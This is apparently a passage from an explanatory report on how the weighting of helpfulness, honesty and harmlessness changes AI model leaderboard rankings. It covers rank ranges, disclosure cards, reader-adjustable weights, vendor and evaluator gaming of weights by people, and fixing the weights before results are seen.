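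Setting a minimum weight for each criterion avoids the need for a distribution over weights. If the minimum is 0.1, the permitted weights form a smaller triangle, and each corner gives one criterion 0.8 and the other two 0.1. A model that outscores another at all three corners outscores it throughout the triangle. This test settles the order of 39 pairs of models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3.5-27B, where Haiku leads.

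### A sample statement

"GPT-5 mini ranks first" is true at equal weights, but a reader could easily take it as a finding about the models alone. A fuller statement would be:

With equal weights on helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, GPT-5 mini ranks first of 15 models, but its lead of 0.13 points over Claude Haiku 4.5 is smaller than the sampling error. Claude Haiku 4.5 moves ahead if the weight on harmlessness rises from 0.333 to 0.344. If all possible weights count equally, Claude Haiku 4.5 ranks first under 41 percent of them, GPT-5 mini under 36 percent, Gemini 3 Flash under 21 percent and Qwen3.5-27B under 3 percent. Of the 105 pairs of models, 20 stay in the same order under all possible weights, and 40 do so under at least 95 percent of them. The evaluator chose the three tests and the equal weights after the scores were public.

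A hospital worried mainly about jailbreaks might buy GPT-5 mini after reading the short version, while the fuller version would lead it to choose Claude Haiku 4.5, or at least to look more closely at its own priorities.

Some benchmarks already publish statements of this kind. *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing* (2026), which measures how far prompts change a model's writing register, acknowledges that its combined score contains four constants "set by judgement". The same four models stayed at the top and the same two at the bottom under every scoring rule it tried. It describes the order within the top three as an artefact of the weights, since one component alone puts Gemma-3-27B first and the published rule puts DeepSeek-V3.2 first. It tried only a limited set of rules, so other weights might still change the top four.

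### Rank ranges and tiers

A range of ranks is easier to read than a full table of acceptabilities. The next table gives the ranges, calculated from the published scores, for the five models that rank highest under equal weights.

| Model | Rank at equal weights | Range over all weights | Range with each weight within 0.10 of one third |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 1 | 1 to 6 | 1 to 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 | 1 to 9 | 1 to 2 |
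| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 3 | 2 to 12 | 3 to 4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 4 | 1 to 12 | 4 to 5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5 | 1 to 12 | 3 to 5 |

To find these ranges, the evaluator has to search the edges and inside of the triangle as well as its corners. Qwen3.5-27B ranks 11th on helpfulness alone, 10th on honesty alone and first on harmlessness alone, but it falls to 12th with weights of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.

The last column shows that, for any weights in that band, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 rank above the other three models. An evaluator who can defend the band could report two tiers instead of ranks, with those two models in the first tier and the other three in the second.

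Models don't always divide neatly into tiers. Suppose two models share a tier unless one outranks the other under at least 95 percent of uniform weights. GPT-5 mini would then share a tier with both Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3.5-27B, but those two couldn't share a tier with each other, because Claude Haiku 4.5 outranks Qwen3.5-27B under 97.4 percent of weights. In such cases, rank ranges are more accurate than tiers.

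An evaluator ranking thousands of entries can summarise the rank ranges by score band. In *ABAQUS*, Massoud and Ahmadi (2026) rated 8,168 languages from 0 to 100 on the resources available for language technology, such as text collections, dictionaries and models. They recalculated the ranking 1,000 times, each time multiplying each of the six weights by a random factor between 0.5 and 1.5. The third column below shows how many places the middle 90 percent of a language's ranks typically covered.

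| Score | Languages | Typical width of the rank range | Languages that stayed in the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 to 100 | 194 | 17 places | 96.6% |
| 20 to 50 | 1,444 | 292 places | 85.7% |
| 10 to 20 | 518 | 244 places | 77.1% |
| Above 0 and below 10 | 2,403 | 514 places | 96.7% |

Massoud and Ahmadi advise treating the individual ranks of languages that score below 50 as only indicative. In the lowest band, a language's exact rank means little, but the finding that it has very few resources is secure. The 10 to 20 band is less reliable as a tier, because nearly a quarter of its languages left it when the weights changed.

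### Why the range of weights matters

*Mitigating subjectivity and bias in AI development indices* applied SMAA to the 2023 Global AI Index, in which the media company Tortoise ranked 62 countries on seven criteria. Tortoise's weights ranged from 0.26 for research to 0.04 for government strategy.

With random weights and no information about priorities, the United States, China and Singapore kept the top three places, but the United Kingdom fell from fourth to seventh. When the random weights had to follow Tortoise's order of importance, the United Kingdom stayed fourth. Its place therefore depends on accepting that research and commercial ventures matter most, which is more useful to know than just that its rank is "sensitive". The order of Canada and South Korea, fifth and sixth, is much less secure, since they swap when 0.01 of weight moves from operating environment to infrastructure.

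The study built new rankings from its pairwise winning indices and judged them more robust than Tortoise's because they were closer to the simulated rankings. The new rankings were themselves derived from the simulations, so the method partly guarantees this result. The result doesn't show that the new order is a better measure of national AI capacity.

Tortoise set its weights partly by how complete the data were, giving less weight to indicators with gaps. A reader who took the weights as measures of importance would misunderstand them, so an evaluator should publish the reasons for its weights along with the numbers.

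#### A disclosure card

In *SafetyRepro*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) proposed a standard record for choices of this kind. They tested three open-weight models on five alignment benchmarks while varying the prompt template, the randomness of the answers, the number of worked examples in the prompt and the scoring method. On XSTest, which measures needless refusals, all six possible rankings of the three models occurred among the 48 combinations of settings.

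Their "GRID card" has six fields:

- the exact settings used
- the score under those settings
- the range of scores across a named set of other settings
- how often the model's pass or fail verdict changes at a stated threshold
- how well the rankings of a declared list of models agree across settings
- what the evaluator did not vary

An evaluator could add the weights to the first field and the range of plausible weights to the third. For each pair of models, Li, Fan and Zhuang also report the share of settings whose result goes against the majority verdict. The equivalent for weights is the smaller of the two pairwise winning indices, which is 43.5 percent for GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 under uniform weights.

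Li, Fan and Zhuang call the card a starting point and warn that a developer can game it by picking a favourable range of settings. Ranges of weights can be gamed in the same way. An evaluator who wanted GPT-5 mini to look secure could truthfully report that it comes first whenever each weight is within 0.009 of one third. For high-stakes uses, Li, Fan and Zhuang suggest that someone other than the party making the claim should control the card.

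### Weights that readers can set

A leaderboard can also let readers choose the weights. *Who Defines "Best"?* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents such an interface, built from 135,634 votes on LMArena, where people compare the answers of two language models. Its weights apply to topics instead of qualities such as helpfulness. About 30 percent of the prompts concerned software development or AI, so those topics strongly influence a ranking that counts every vote equally. None of the eight Claude models was in the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for data processing and analysis.

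The interface lets a reader select topics, change their weights and see the new ranking immediately. The reader can also open the prompts behind a result to check that a topic contains the kind of question they care about.

Ten people with experience of building or evaluating AI systems tried the tool in 45-minute sessions, each choosing one of ten models for a particular use. Several found that broad topics contained material irrelevant to their work and removed it. One participant ignored a model's perfect record on a mathematics topic because it rested on few votes. Two gave some topics double weight, and another discounted a topic mentally without changing its weight. The study shows that people can use such a tool thoughtfully, but it had no comparison group and didn't test whether the tool helped them choose better models.

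Jung and colleagues warn that users may set weights to suit narrow goals or their organisation's biases, or without fully understanding the choices. A page with adjustable weights should therefore open with a reasoned default and show the uncertainty in each score.

#### Vendors and flattering weights

Vendors could use adjustable weights to advertise whichever ranking puts their model first. They can already do this with any published table of scores, and hiding the scores would mainly stop readers from checking the claim. The scores also limit what a vendor can claim, since 11 of the 15 models in the worked example do not rank first under any weighting of the three criteria.

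The maker of Qwen3.5-27B could truthfully advertise first place under weights of 0.05, 0.05 and 0.9. A leaderboard can make such claims less misleading by requiring anyone who quotes a custom ranking to report the weights and the model's first-rank acceptability, which is the share of weightings that put it first. Disclosing that Qwen3.5-27B comes first under 2.6 percent of weightings would weaken the advertisement. When all nine services are included, vendors have more opportunity to choose favorable weights, since at least eight models can come first.

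Providers may also control which models appear in the ranking. The *aiXamine* platform lets them make a model's results private after the evaluation. Closely related models compete for first place, so a provider could raise one model's acceptability by hiding a similar one. A dated list of every model evaluated, including those later withdrawn, would let readers see which models had been removed.

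Another risk arises when the test questions are secret and developers can submit models repeatedly. Each result from the leaderboard reveals something about the hidden questions, which a developer could use to tune the next submission. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) studies a leaderboard that receives a model and a requested weighting in each round, both of which can depend on earlier results. The paper examines how many test items the benchmark needs for the best score so far to remain accurate. Reweighting a fixed table of public scores doesn't carry this risk, because it reveals nothing new.

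### Readers who want one number

Many readers want a single ranking and won't study acceptabilities or rank ranges. That is reasonable, since a buyer usually has to pick one model. The evaluator can put a default ranking at the top of the page with one qualification beside it, such as "first place changes if harmlessness gets one more percentage point of weight", and put the full tables further down.

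A single order can still serve different groups badly. Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, in *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, give an example with six models, a to f. In one population, 60 percent of users prefer them in alphabetical order and 40 percent in the reverse order. In a second population, the share of users who prefer one model to another is the same as in the first for every pair, but each user's favourite is a, b or c. LMArena's standard method, which fits one quality score per model to the votes, ranks the models from a to f in both cases. The top three include every user's favourite in the second population, but in the first they are the three models that 40 percent of users like least.

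Haghtalab and colleagues therefore propose that no more than 1/k of users should prefer the same lower-ranked model to all of the top k models in a ranking. Their algorithm guarantees a looser version of this condition. In experiments based on LMArena data, it did better than its guarantee, while the standard method could violate the condition.

The equal-weight order in the worked example meets the condition if users' priorities are spread evenly over the triangle. Gemini 3 Flash is fifth, and 20.8 percent of users would prefer it to all four models above it, which is less than the permitted 25 percent. But if half of all users gave helpfulness the highest weight and the rest were split equally between honesty and harmlessness, with weights spread evenly within each group, about 28 percent would prefer Gemini 3 Flash to those four models. The ranking would then fail the condition, so a publisher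 who wants one fair order still needs to know what its readers value.

### Fixing weights before seeing the results

An evaluator who has seen the scores can determine which model wins by choosing among reasonable weights. In the worked example, weights of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 are as easy to justify afterwards as equal weights, and they put a different model first. This can happen without dishonesty, because evaluators have less reason to question weights that produce the result they expected.

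The remedy is to publish the weights in a dated file before testing any model. The file should also specify the tests, how the scores are scaled, the range of plausible weights and the models to be compared. If only the weights were fixed, the evaluator could still change the winner by switching to another harmlessness test.

*SafetyRepro* shows how to report the evaluator's influence on a ranking. Li, Fan and Zhuang fixed the settings, the permitted combinations and the definition of their measure in advance and kept a timestamped record. They list the choices they made after seeing the results, including which comparisons to highlight and which pass thresholds to use as illustrations. They point out that the timestamp prevents later changes to the rules but doesn't make the chosen settings representative of common practice.

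Publishing weights early lets developers concentrate on the heaviest tests, but keeping them secret also has a drawback. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026), a review of a competition for industrial AI agents, warns that rankings with several weighted components can depend on choices that participants can't see. As a compromise, an evaluator can first publish a cryptographic hash of the weights file, a short code that would no longer match if anyone edited the file, and then release the file itself with the results.

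If the weights have to change, for example because a test turns out to be faulty, the evaluator should publish the rankings under both the old and new weights and explain the change.

When scores are already public, as in the worked example, the evaluator can no longer fix the weights in advance but can ask people who haven't seen the results to set them. Swing weighting makes this possible because participants need only the lowest and highest score on each criterion, not the names of the models that got them.
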